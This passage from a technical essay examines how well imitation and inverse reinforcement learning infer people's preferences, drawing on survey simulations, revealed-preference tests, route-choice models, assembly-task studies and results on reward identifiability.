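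Measuring how consistently people answer or act requires collecting data from them twice. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024, since revised with newer models), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, surveyed them, and asked them the same survey questions again two weeks later. A language model then predicted each person's answers from the interview and the survey, with those answers removed. The data are survey answers, not sequences of actions, but the arithmetic is the same. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, random guessing was right 35 per cent of the time, choosing the sample's most common answer 59.3 per cent, and the best prompted simulation 72.8 per cent. People matched their own earlier answers 79.5 per cent of the time.

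The simulation's score of 72.8 per cent is 92 per cent of the retest figure of 79.5 per cent. The normalised score is 0.85 if the baseline is random guessing and 0.67 if it is the most common answer. The 0.67 is the fairest figure for a claim about individuals, because anyone can give the most common answer without knowing the person. A simulation that knew only the person's demographic details got 60.4 per cent right, which is 76 per cent of the retest figure but only 0.05 when normalised against the most common answer.

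Park and colleagues also had people play five economic games for real money. Choices in these games come closer to revealing preferences than answers to opinion questions do. Imitators given people's interviews and surveys predicted these choices no better than imitators given only demographic details. Their average errors were 0.29 and 0.27 respectively, compared with 0.21 for people's own repeat play.

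Two more studies show how much a result can depend on the baseline. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, built digital twins of 2,058 people from their answers to some 500 questions. The twins scored 71.72 per cent, against 81.72 for people's own retest and 59.17 for random guessing. The ratio of twin to retest is 88 per cent, but the normalised score, which first subtracts the random-guessing score from both, is 0.56. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people back for 19 new studies and added tougher baselines. Accuracy was 0.629 for random answers, 0.734 for the language model with no information about the person, 0.746 for the model with 14 demographic facts, and 0.748 for the full twin. Most of the match therefore came from the model's general predictions about people. The correlation between twins and their humans,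 which tests whether the twins predict who is above or below average, was about 0.20, compared with 0.145 for demographics alone, so the extra answers improved the correlation even though they barely changed accuracy.

Retest agreement is not a strict upper limit. Two of the kitchen person's evenings, drawn at random, agree 54 per cent of the time, yet the dishes-first imitator matches 70 per cent of them. It manages this because it doesn't reproduce the person's variation. Correlations behave in a similar way, and a formula that *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) takes from earlier work corrects for the noise on both sides:

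corrected r = r(model, people) / √(r(model, model) × r(people, people))

Here r(people, people) is the correlation between two random halves of the human data, and r(model, model) is the same for the model. If the human halves correlate at 0.64, a model that never varies and captures everything except the noise would correlate with people at √0.64, or 0.80. Park and colleagues applied this kind of correction to their ordered survey questions, which raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.74.

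For rankings, *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) computes an upper and a lower bound on the ceiling. Averaging everyone's ranks and re-ranking the averages gives the single ranking that correlates best with the group. Testing it on the same people gives the upper bound, and leaving each person out of the average used to predict them gives the lower bound. If we treat each evening as a person, the average positions are 1.4 for dishes, 1.7 for sweeping and 2.9 for rubbish, so the best single ranking is DSR. It stays DSR whichever evening we leave out.

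This is harder for sequences of actions, because the same situation has to occur twice. *Reason to Play* (2026) concludes that researchers could not estimate a ceiling for brain recordings from people learning video games. Players' paths diverged quickly, and a player who tried a level again knew more than the first time. The paper suggests remedies such as repeating levels after the player has mastered the rules, and adding corridors that every player must walk through in the same way. The corridors would help measure noise, but would reveal as little about what the player wants as the forced steps in the kitchen do.

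### Would random choices have passed?

Economists face a similar baseline problem. They often test whether someone's purchases are consistent with any preference ordering, and a careless shopper may pass. Suppose a shopper has £12 to spend. On Monday apples cost £3 and pears £4, and the shopper buys three pears. Three apples would have cost £9, so the purchase suggests that the shopper prefers the pears. On Tuesday the prices swap, and the shopper buys three apples when three pears would have cost £9. The two purchases contradict each other. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including cycles that involve more than two purchases. Purchases satisfy GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function fits them.

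In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed asking how often random choices would pass. Suppose the shopper picks at random what share of the money to spend on apples. The choices contradict each other only if the shopper spends less than 3/7 of the money on apples on Monday and less than 3/7 on pears on Tuesday. The probability of this is 9/49, so a random shopper passes about 82 per cent of the time. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, get the same 82 per cent in their two-good illustration, and 95 per cent after adding a third good. They prove that, for a fixed number of observations, the random pass rate approaches 100 per cent exponentially fast as the number of goods grows, provided relative prices keep varying and stay within bounds. A contradiction requires spending to be concentrated on particular goods, and random spending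 over many goods tends to spread out. Supermarket data, with few observations and thousands of products, can therefore pass almost automatically.

More observations restore the power of the test. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), each subject made 25 choices, and 99.9 per cent of simulated random choosers failed the test. After subtracting the random pass rate, the language model GPT scored higher than the human subjects for all four kinds of choice. For food, GPT scored 92 percentage points and the humans scored 43. A high score shows that some preference ordering fits the choices, but the chooser can also be a program.

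The answer also depends on how the random choices are generated. *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2019) simulated choices from ten budgets in several ways, and between 23 and 68 per cent of the simulated choosers passed GARP. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces the idea of a random benchmark to Gary Becker in 1962 and notes a later version that draws from choices people actually made, which is usually more realistic than drawing uniformly. A genuine pass in one setting also does not carry over to another. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) found no correlation between people's consistency in laboratory gambles and their consistency in supermarket food shopping.

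Bronars's test shows that the kitchen record has no power. The person faces the same three orders every evening, so if ties are allowed, any record fits a preference ordering that ranks the three equally. If ties are not allowed, only a person who chooses the same order every evening can pass. The real person fails this version, and the random imitator would pass it in only about one in a thousand sets of ten evenings.

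### Scoring each step or letting the imitator run

To measure next-action accuracy, the scorer returns the imitator to the person's own history after every answer. On the SRD evening, the dishes-first imitator gets the first job wrong, and the scorer then tests its next choice with only the floor swept, a point it would never have reached on its own. In longer tasks, the difference between following the person's history and acting alone can be enormous. A driving program that drifts towards the kerb encounters views that no careful driver's record contains, so it is more likely to err again.

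A rough calculation shows how errors accumulate. Suppose an imitator errs with probability ε at each step while it is still on the person's path, and never recovers from its first error. An error at step t of T spoils the remaining T − t + 1 steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most

ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

With an error rate of 1 per cent and 100 steps, the expected number of steps affected by errors is about 37, and the bound is 50.5. If each error affected only its own step, the expected number would be one. Doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the bound. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell established this quadratic growth for behavioural cloning in 2010.

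When an imitator copies continuous movements, such as a robot arm's, its error can grow exponentially. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) compares the imitator's error on the expert's own states with its error when it runs alone. The paper links the gap to stability, meaning how strongly a small disturbance changes what follows. In a stable system the disturbance dies away, so a low error on the expert's states is a better sign that the imitator will also do well alone.

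One remedy is a method called DAgger. As *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it, the imitator runs by itself, the expert supplies the correct action for each state the imitator reached, and training resumes with those actions included. This requires an expert who is still available. Tran, Bui and Mai's review of research on travel behaviour, *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), notes that consulting the expert is rarely possible with records of past journeys.

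Recent robot experiments show how far apart the two scores can be. *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026) reports that ordinary behavioural cloning, which predicts one action at a time, succeeded in 0.5 per cent of attempts when run on its own, averaged over 51 tasks. The best of five modified versions reached 9.8 per cent. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) used simulated robots and scripted demonstrations designed to resemble human ones. On two tasks, the imitators got worse at predicting unseen demonstrations as training continued, but their success at the task generally held steady or rose. Stopping training at the best prediction score would have produced a substantially worse robot. A different error measure, the squared distance between predicted and demonstrated actions, tracked success better but levelled off while success was still rising.

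More data doesn't necessarily close the gap. Park and Levine gave one-step imitators an effectively unlimited supply of fresh demonstrations on two other tasks, and the imitators still failed almost completely. Imitators that committed to 25 actions at a time did well. Committing to more actions at once leaves fewer chances for new mistakes that compound, but this may not fully explain the difference. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) tested imitators that choose anew at every step from a slightly out-of-date observation. These did about as well as imitators that commit in advance, despite having just as many chances to err. On several tasks, though, imitators with nearly equal prediction error differed markedly in success, which suggests that committing in advance also makes errors less damaging.

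A robot that drops the cup when running alone may have the right goal but poor control, so its failure is weak evidence that it has the person's preference wrong. A high next-action score is also weak evidence that the program would bring about what the person wants.

### From taxi drivers to Google Maps

Some of the largest tests of inferred preferences have studied route choice. Long after the Pittsburgh taxi study, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) worked with a road network of about 200 million states in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*. Their largest reward model has 360 million parameters.

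The 16 to 24 per cent improvement in "route quality" mentioned earlier measures agreement with drivers, not whether anyone had a better journey. A recommended route counts as correct only if it matches the driver's whole route exactly. For driving worldwide, the share of exact matches rose from 42.8 per cent under a hand-tuned baseline to 49.6 per cent, a relative gain of about 16 per cent. The overlap between recommended and actual routes, which gives partial credit, rose from 0.691 to 0.721, or about 4 per cent. The 24 per cent figure is for mopeds and other two-wheelers, which had no worldwide data. In the nine test cities reported, their share of exact matches rose from 44.8 to 55.6 per cent.

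The driving results for those nine cities show the same conflict between measures as the kitchen does.

| Model | Exact match | Overlap | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 0.657 | not reported |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 0.682 | not reported |
| Maximum entropy, simple weighted features | 45.2% | 0.694 | 4.44 |
| Maximum entropy, a separate reward for every link | 49.2% | 0.709 | 26.75 |
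| Maximum entropy, link rewards plus a neural network | 50.1% | 0.706 | 2.89 |
| Barnes and colleagues' method, same rewards | 50.3% | 0.709 | 2.88 |

Giving every link in the road network its own reward raised the exact match by four points but made the likelihood about six times worse. The model was probably overconfident, picking the right route more often but giving almost no probability to many other routes that drivers took. Adding a neural network fixed the likelihood. With the same rewards, the new method beat maximum entropy by only a fraction of a point, so most of the improvement came from the richer reward model.

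The baseline, which always chooses the fastest route, matches drivers exactly in about four trips out of ten, assuming only that they dislike delay. The main results do not include an upper limit for comparison, such as how often the same driver takes the same route twice, so it is hard to tell whether 50 per cent is far from the best possible. The study separated training and test trips by date within a two-week period. Tran and colleagues warn that such a split is a weak test of whether a model generalises when the same travellers, destinations and nearby roads appear on both sides. For example, a commuter's trip one week could help to predict the same trip the next.

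A model can also match drivers' routes more closely without describing their preferences more accurately. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model learned to give the gated stretch a large positive reward. This corrected the route, but the reward compensates for the map error and doesn't show that drivers prefer gates. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their method will learn some rewards that don't reflect users' true preferences. The trips also came from people using the app's navigation mode, so many drivers were presumably following directions from Google Maps. Tran and colleagues caution that routes selected by a platform may not reveal what the population prefers.

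## Telling preference from constraint and habit in the order of actions

The second premise is that a match comes from the person's preference and not from constraint or habit. A neighbour with the same three jobs might start with the dishes on all ten evenings. An imitator could match that record perfectly, but that order has several possible explanations, and in most of them the neighbour has no particular liking for starting with the dishes.

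### What else can fix an order

Physical constraints can force people to act in a particular order, whatever they prefer. In *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks*, Nemlekar, Guan and colleagues (2021) studied people building a model aeroplane, who had to insert a bolt before they could screw it in. An imitator can reproduce this order without learning anything about the builder's preferences. Instructions can also determine the order. The researchers asked participants to plan the fastest assembly they could, which gave anyone who preferred to save the enjoyable parts for last a reason not to.

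A habit can persist after the constraint that caused it is gone. Perhaps the neighbour once lived in a flat where the hot water ran out by eight, began washing up first, and has never reconsidered. Researchers don't always separate habit from preference. Chen (2023), in *Learning Task Preferences from Real-World Data*, learns people's "preferences" for preparing meals and uses them to detect when someone departs from their usual behaviour. That may suit a robot that offers help when a routine breaks down, but the way someone usually cooks might not be the way they would choose on reflection.

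The layout of a workplace can make one order more convenient than another. In *Transfer Learning of Human Preferences for Proactive Robot Assistance in Assembly Tasks*, Nemlekar, Dhanaraj and colleagues (2023) had a robot fetch parts for people building the same aeroplane. The builders had to return each tool unless their next action needed it, so they often had to choose between keeping the same tool and continuing with the same part. When the researchers let a new group keep their tools, more people took into account whether the next action used the same part.

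Beliefs about risk can also affect the order of actions. The neighbour may wash up first because they think dirty plates attract mice. This reflects a preference for a kitchen without mice, just as the aeroplane builders may have preferred less trouble with tools. But an observer who concluded that the neighbour likes to start with the dishes would wrongly expect them to keep doing so after they got a cat and stopped worrying about mice.

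### Finding the compulsory steps

A robot that knows which parts of an order are compulsory can rearrange the rest. Researchers represent the compulsory parts with a precedence graph, in which each step is a node and a path of arrows from step A to step B means that A must come before B. *TaPeR* (Röfer, Stepanova and Valada, 2026) gives the example of an electronic device whose battery and circuit board can be installed in either order, as long as both are in place before the case closes. The kitchen's graph has one arrow, from sweeping to rubbish.

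One way to recover the graph is to treat every order in the demonstrations as compulsory until a demonstration breaks it. Pardowitz and others proposed this counterexample rule in 2007, and it works on the original kitchen record. The SDR evenings rule out the link from dishes to sweeping, the SRD evening rules out the link from dishes to rubbish, and only the link from sweeping to rubbish remains. But the rule works only if the sample includes those evenings. Three evenings drawn at random from the ten have a 29 per cent chance of all being DSR, which would leave DSR as the only order the rule allows.

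TaPeR, the method that Röfer and colleagues introduce, starts with a probability instead. If k of n demonstrations show step A before step B, its first estimate that A has to precede B is

T = 1 − I_½(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

where I is the regularised incomplete beta function. To see what this measures, let θ be the long-run share of demonstrations in which A comes first, and suppose that at the start every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. After the demonstrations, the plausibility of each value is proportional to θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The term I_½ is the fraction of the area under that curve that lies below one half. T is therefore the probability that A comes first more often than not.

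If A came first in all three demonstrations, the area below one half is (1/2)⁴, or 1/16, and T is 0.94. In the kitchen record, sweeping came before the rubbish on all ten evenings, so T is 1 − (1/2)¹¹, or 0.9995. The dishes came before sweeping on seven of the ten evenings, so T is 0.89.

"More often than not" is much weaker than "necessarily". If the person kept to the same proportions for a hundred evenings and did the dishes before sweeping on seventy of them, T would exceed 0.9999, even though the other thirty evenings would have shown that the order was optional. The neighbour always starts with the dishes, so dishes before sweeping scores 0.9995, the same as sweeping before rubbish. The first order is a personal routine and the second is needed because the sweepings go into the rubbish, but their frequencies would stay identical however long the observer watched.

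### What the objects add

Röfer and colleagues also consider which objects each step involves. They divide a demonstration into the moments when a person takes hold of an object and the moments when they let it go. A link between two steps keeps its full timing score if, for example, the person picks up an object in one and puts it down in the other, or picks up a tool in one and uses it to move something in the other. A person has to pick up tongs, for instance, before moving sausages with them.

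TaPeR also uses the final positions of objects. If a fork always ends up in nearly the same position relative to the plate, the plate's position probably affects where the fork goes, so the link from placing the plate to placing the fork keeps more of its score. Links without such a spatial relationship keep only 5 per cent of their score.

We can follow the arithmetic in the kitchen if we simplify and treat each job as one step. TaPeR first reduces the score of any pair that appears in both orders. With timing alone, the reduced score is

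T(2T − 1)²

which is 0.998 for sweeping before rubbish and 0.53 for dishes before sweeping. TaPeR drops links that score below 0.2, so timing alone would keep both and make washing up first compulsory, even though the person swept first on three evenings. The objects correct this. The sweepings feature in both sweeping and taking out the rubbish, so that link keeps its 0.998. The dishes have no part in sweeping, so that link falls to 5 per cent of 0.53, or about 0.03, and drops out. The neighbour's invariable routine drops out as well, at 0.05.

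Röfer and colleagues tested the method on 16 short tasks from an existing collection and eight longer ones that they recorded themselves, such as making muffins and delivering three cups of coffee on a tray. They compared the recovered graphs with graphs they had drawn by hand, using the F1 score, which penalises missing and extra arrows and equals 1 for a perfect graph. On the longer tasks, where the demonstrators had deliberately varied the order of their actions, TaPeR did best with two or three demonstrations. With more, the counterexample rule did better, because varied demonstrations supply the exceptions it needs.

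The researchers then selected demonstrations with similar orders, to simulate people who favour one way of working. The counterexample rule scored 0.82 and TaPeR 0.92, slightly below TaPeR's 0.95 on the varied demonstrations. Using evidence from objects and positions as well as timing improved results by 11 to 14 per cent here, compared with 1 to 4 per cent when the order varied. TaPeR was also less affected by confusion between similar steps. When such steps had a 30 per cent chance of being swapped in the varied data, its score fell by 0.07 and the counterexample rule's by 0.20. The researchers also used three of the recovered graphs to run a real robot, which could carry a cube representing a shopping bag to three shops in any order.

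Shared objects are still an imperfect sign of necessity. A plumber has to close the stopcock before unscrewing a tap, but may not handle the same object in both steps, so TaPeR would probably discount a real constraint. TaPeR could also wrongly treat a convention as a requirement if people always put the plates down before the forks, even though they could lay the forks first and leave room for the plates.

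TaPeR treats a demonstrator's favourite order as a bias to remove, whereas someone studying preferences wants to keep it. The graph is still useful to them because it identifies the steps that reveal nothing about the person, such as the 17 of 30 kitchen actions that were forced. It can't explain the other 13. Even if the graph shows that the dishes didn't have to come first, the person could have put them first out of habit, because of where the sink is, or for fear of mice.

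### Predicting how someone builds an aeroplane

If a person's preference explains those free choices, it should help predict what they do in a different task. The 2021 aeroplane study tested this with 19 graduate students. Each completed a short six-step assembly, which took about four minutes, and the 17-step aeroplane, which took about nine. Some started with the short task and others with the aeroplane. The researchers demonstrated the actions in a random order and did not tell participants about the plan to predict one task from the other.

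Nemlekar and colleagues modelled each builder's reward as a weighted sum of six features:

- using the same part as in the previous action
- using the same tool as in the previous action
- doing physically hard actions early
- doing physically hard actions late
- doing mentally hard actions early
- doing mentally hard actions late

Participants rated the physical and mental effort of every action. The model multiplies an action's effort by the fraction of the task still to come for the "early" features, and by the fraction already done for the "late" features. An action rated 4 that comes a quarter of the way through the task adds 3 to the early feature and 1 to the late one. Maximum-entropy IRL estimated each person's weights from their one demonstration of the short task. At each step of the aeroplane task, the model then predicted the action leading to the highest total reward under those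 weights.

| How the program chose its prediction | Next actions right |
|---|---|
| At random from the actions possible at that step | 54.3% |
| With random weights on the six features | 82.8% |
| With the person's own weights from the short task | 86.6% |

The person's own weights beat random actions by 32 points, but random weights also beat them by more than 28. Most of the match came from the task and the choice of features, and only about four points came from knowing how this person weighed those features. One likely reason is that the aeroplane has four propellers, so any model that favours staying with the same part or tool will tend to predict that anyone who has just screwed on one propeller will screw on the next. Fewer choices also remain towards the end of the build, which makes the last steps easy to predict.

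The four points are statistically significant, and they may understate how personal the order is, because the program with random weights still used each participant's own effort ratings. The evidence is clearer at the first step, where three actions were possible and both random methods were right a third of the time. Participants' own weights correctly predicted the first action for 11 of the 19 people, or 58 per cent. Guessing among three actions would do that well about one time in forty. However, the study did not compare these results with predictions using another participant's weights. If most people began with the same action, a program that always predicted the most popular first action could have done as well.

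The weights also depended on the questionnaire. No two participants had identical weights, even when they did the short task in the same order, because they rated the effort differently. For participants who used the same order, the differences in inferred preferences came from these ratings, not from the order of their actions.

One participant's results show how the predictions went wrong. The model got 15 of the 17 actions right, but it inferred that the person preferred to leave mentally hard work until late, because the last three actions of their short task happened to need more mental effort than the first three. The researchers concluded that the participant only wanted to put off physically hard work. Six actions were too few for the model to reliably distinguish a coincidence from a preference.

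Another participant did mentally hard actions early in the short task, and the model correctly predicted they would start the aeroplane with the action they found most mentally demanding. For the fifth step, it predicted they would screw on the propeller hub, but they left that until the end. Based on participants' comments afterwards, the researchers suspected this person feared the propellers would break during the rest of the build. None of the six features covers fragility, so the model could not represent this reason. An observer with only those features might have concluded that the participant had become less keen on doing hard work early.

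The instruction to be fast makes even the successful predictions harder to interpret. Two builders may both want to finish as soon as possible but disagree about whether starting with the hard parts is quicker. The model would assign them different preference weights, even though they differ only in what they believe.

### Correcting the weights and asking for reasons

In the 2023 follow-up, 18 people built the aeroplane while a robot reached for the parts it predicted they would need next. This time everyone did the short task first, so that the robot could make an initial estimate of their weights. Whenever it predicted the wrong action, the robot re-estimated the weights from what the person had done so far and its own predictions for the rest of the build.

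Nemlekar and colleagues used the recorded builds to compare this system with two simpler ones. This system predicted 81.8 per cent of actions correctly. One that started from random weights and corrected them in the same way reached 79.2 per cent, and one that used the weights from the short task without correction reached 76.9 per cent. Starting from the person's earlier weights therefore added 2.6 percentage points, and correcting them during the build added 4.9. Both gains are statistically significant but modest. If the weights from the short task had fully captured a stable preference, there would have been little to correct.

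The full system could also ask for a reason when someone did an action more than three steps earlier or later than the robot predicted. The robot then offered a list of considerations missing from its model, which in the main study included the space that parts take up. Seven of the 18 participants said they had considered space, but it changed the order enough to trigger the question for only four of them. For the other three, this reason hardly showed in the order of their actions.

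To test the questions properly, the researchers recruited ten more people, removed the "same part" feature from the model and let the builders keep their tools. The robot predicted 71 per cent of actions correctly when it could only adjust the existing weights, and 84 per cent when it could ask questions and add the missing feature. The researchers had designed the task so that this feature would matter, so the gain would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Learning one of the builder's reasons still raised accuracy by 13 points, compared with four points from the personal weights in the original study.

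### Three ways to build a bookcase

Comparing people in the same situation is another way to separate preference from constraint. If everyone has the same furniture, room and instructions, these alone can't explain why two people follow different orders.

In *Two-Stage Clustering of Human Preferences for Action Prediction in Assembly Tasks* (2021), Nemlekar, Modi and colleagues asked 20 people to assemble an IKEA bookcase, and 18 finished. The bookcase had 17 parts and 32 connections, which people could make in more than 24! (about 6 × 10²³) orders. Participants received no instructions about the order but, as in the aeroplane study, had to plan ahead and work as fast as they could.

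The researchers grouped the participants by the number of changes needed to turn one person's sequence of stages into another's, and found three main groups. Fourteen people made all the connections between long and short boards in one go. Some people attached all the shelves in a row, while others alternated between shelves and boards. Of those who attached the shelves in a row, some fixed every shelf to the boards on one side before turning to the other side, and others fixed both sides of a shelf before picking up the next.

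With so many possible orders, 18 people working independently would almost never agree by chance. Much of the agreement probably comes from the bookcase itself, since repeating the same kind of connection saves effort for almost anyone. The differences between the groups are better evidence of something personal, which could be taste, earlier experience with flat-pack furniture, or different ideas about which way is fastest. Convenience of layout seems less likely to explain the two ways of attaching shelves, because very similar patterns appeared when 20 other people assembled shelves in an online game, where they had nothing heavy to lift and no storage area to walk to.

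To test whether the groups helped with prediction, the researchers left out each participant in turn, grouped the others and predicted which parts the omitted participant would need next. Predictions were 69.3 per cent accurate with groups based on individual connections and 79.6 per cent accurate with groups based on the order of the main stages. Adding the differences within stages raised accuracy to 82.0 per cent. The order of the main stages was therefore a better guide than the exact sequence, in which many differences, such as which of several shelves came first, did not affect which part was needed.

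We can't tell how much of the 82 per cent accuracy depends on knowing a person's group without knowing the accuracy when everyone is treated as one group. Some participants fitted none of the groups, and the predictions for them were worse. Others had identical records for a while and then diverged. For example, two participants followed the same sequence until about the twelfth step, so an observer could not have predicted from their earlier actions which way either would go.

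### People whose preferences are known

None of these assembly studies independently recorded what people preferred. They tested predictions of behaviour, which can be correct even if people acted from habit or a belief about speed. Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, instead asked 21 people to choose a preference from a set before making three pizzas with a robot. The preferences concerned the order of the ingredients, such as cheese before sauce, or how many ingredients could be in the workspace at once. The robot passed the ingredients, and the person put them on the pizza.

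The researchers modelled the person's reward as the sum of two parts:

R = R_goal + γR_pref

The goal part rewards actions that help produce the right pizza, the preference part rewards doing so in the way the person prefers, and γ sets their relative importance. This separates what the task requires from what the person prefers. If the recipe calls for olives, adding them is not evidence that the person likes to add them early.

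Candon and colleagues then estimated the preference from the person's own actions, from button presses that approved or disapproved of the robot's actions, or from both. They tested each estimate by simulating a robot that followed it and counting how many of its actions departed from the chosen preference. The share was 33 per cent for estimates from actions alone, 47 per cent for button presses and 36 per cent for both together. The differences in how closely the three kinds of estimate matched the true preference were not statistically significant. People's own actions were therefore informative, but three pizzas were far from enough to recover the preference, even in a test where the researchers already knew it and the robot had the set of possibilities.

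Participants in the study picked a preference from a set, and the experimenter went through hypothetical cases with them to make sure they understood it. Someone who then puts the cheese on first for the rest of the session may be keeping to a rule they agreed to, which is closer to following an instruction than to acting on a preference. The study is therefore a good test of whether a program can recover a known ordering, but a weaker test of whether it can recover what somebody wants when nobody has asked them to choose.

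A person's abilities can also look like preferences. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) describes a system that compares the tasks people do themselves with those they hand over to a robot. In one scenario, the user did only tasks that required no bending and asked for help with those that did. When the user then made the vague request "help me with the laundry", the system suggested picking up a sock from the floor. In all ten trials, at least one of the system's top two suggestions was useful and involved bending.

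Aliasghari and Nejat call what the system learns a preference for assistance, but the recorded actions would be the same for a person with a bad back as for one who dislikes bending. The difference doesn't matter for the sock, because both people would welcome the help. It would matter for a doctor, or for a program used to decide whether the person would be happier with a lower washing machine. The scenarios used recorded activities and scripted requests, and the researchers leave it to future user studies to test whether the system's suggestions match what people intend.

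### Choosing a task that leaves room for preference

Researchers can reduce the influence of constraints by choosing what to observe. *Selecting Source Tasks for Transfer Learning of Human Preferences* (Nemlekar, Sivagnanadasan and colleagues, 2024) compares simple maps on which people travel from a start to a finish. On one map, walls force everybody along the same path. On another, people can choose their path, but every path takes the same time and costs the same amount of money. Researchers can't learn from either map how much a traveller cares about saving time compared with saving money. A third map lets people spend money to save time, so their choice is evidence of which matters more to them.

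To score a task before anyone performs it, the researchers simulate people with many different weights and sort them by the behaviour that results. If Pᵢ is the share of weights that lead to behaviour i, the score in bits is

−Σ Pᵢ log₂ Pᵢ

A task that forces everyone to behave alike provides zero bits of information about preference. Suppose people in the kitchen always follow their favourite order, and each of the three possible orders is the favourite of a third of them. One evening's record then provides log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. In the house where the sweepings go straight out of the back door, all six orders are possible, so a record provides log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits, if they are equally popular.

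Nemlekar and colleagues tested their methods of choosing tasks on 22 people who played an online assembly game and 19 who did real assembly. Weights learned from high-scoring short tasks predicted people's actions in longer tasks more accurately. But the score assumes that people act only on their weights. If the neighbour moved to the house with the back door and still started with the dishes every evening, the observer could rule out the old constraint on the sweepings, but the neighbour might still be acting out of habit.

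## Why different rewards can produce the same behaviour

Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, but the inference from match to preference depends on its third premise, that only one preference fits. This problem remains even if an observer has ruled out constraint and habit, knows the person's decision rule and can watch as many evenings as they like.

Some differences between rewards that fit the same behaviour are harmless. Doubling every reward doesn't change which option is better, just as measuring in feet instead of yards doesn't change who is taller. Under softmax choice, doubling the rewards makes a person's choices more consistent, but halving the randomness in those choices has the same effect. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, point out that the two can't be told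 apart from behaviour, so researchers usually set the amount of randomness to one and measure rewards in that unit.

Adding a constant to every reward also leaves behaviour unchanged, as long as every course of action has the same number of steps. With a discount factor β of 0.9, adding 1 to the reward for every job adds 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 to the total reward for each of the three possible evenings in the kitchen. The constant would matter if the person could skip a job, because skipping it would lose the extra reward.

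### Moving reward from one moment to another

A larger family of changes moves reward between the steps of a task. In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues described potential shaping, which attaches a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state. The reward for going from state s to state s′ by action a then becomes

R(s, a, s′) + βΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The person gains a bonus on reaching a state and pays it back on leaving. Over T steps, the total change is

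(βΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + β(βΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + βᵀ⁻¹(βΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁))

The βΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −βΦ(s₁) in the second, and later terms cancel in the same way, which leaves βᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The first of these terms is zero if the task always ends in a state with zero potential, and it shrinks towards zero with βᵀ if the task never ends. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on where the person starts. Shaping therefore changes the value of every policy by the same amount and does not change their ranking.

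The results can look very strange. Take the earlier version of the kitchen in which only clean dishes count and β is 0.9, so that DSR is worth 10, SDR 9 and SRD 8.1. Now give a potential of 40 to the state in which the person has only swept the floor, and zero to every other state. Sweeping first earns 0.9 × 40 = 36, and whatever the person does next loses 40. Washing up second therefore earns −30, and taking out the rubbish second earns −40. The new totals are

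SDR: 36 − 0.9 × 30 = 9

SRD: 36 − 0.9 × 40 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1

DSR never passes through the altered state, so it stays at 10. The original rewards describe someone who wants clean dishes, while the shaped rewards seem to describe someone who loves starting with the broom and hates whatever comes next. An observer could not distinguish these two people using any record of complete evenings.

### Moving reward between possible outcomes

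When an action's outcome depends on chance, rewards can also differ without changing behaviour, as long as each action's average reward stays the same. Suppose sun and rain are equally likely, and someone must decide whether to go for a walk before they know the weather. Staying in is worth 0 to them. If a walk is worth 4 in the sun and 0 in the rain, it is worth 2 on average. It is also worth 2 on average to someone who values it at 2 in any weather, and to someone who values it at 0 in the sun and 4 in the rain, so all three make the same choice.

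In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) use "redistribution" to mean moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. An outcome with zero probability doesn't affect the average, so its reward can be anything.

### What behaviour does settle

Skalse and Abate prove that, for a given environment and discount factor, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution turns one into the other. They then work out what one could learn about the reward function from unlimited data under the usual decision rules.

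Under softmax choice, behaviour fixes the reward up to shaping and redistribution. Half of this is easy to prove, as Kang shows. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every action available in state s, so the probability of an action becomes

exp(Q(s, a) − Φ(s)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′) − Φ(s))

The factor exp(−Φ(s)) appears in every term and cancels, leaving the original probability. The other half of the result is that no other change to the reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, provided that rewards depend only on the state and the action. The economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved this in 2002. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour have since extended the result beyond finite lists of states and actions, which matters for quantities such as the position of a robot arm. In their version, the reward can also change freely in situations that the person never reaches.

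Neither shaping nor redistribution changes the ranking of policies, so an observer who knows that a person follows a softmax rule can recover the whole ranking, even though the reward function remains ambiguous.

A person who always takes the best option reveals less about their preferences. Their behaviour shows which actions are best in each state, but the observer can assign almost any value to the others as long as they stay worse. Skalse and Abate show that in every environment, except one with a single state and two actions, some rewards have the same best policies but rank the other policies differently. In the exception, knowing the better action is enough to know the full ranking. If the person also always chooses the same one of two equally good options, the observer can't tell a tie from a preference.

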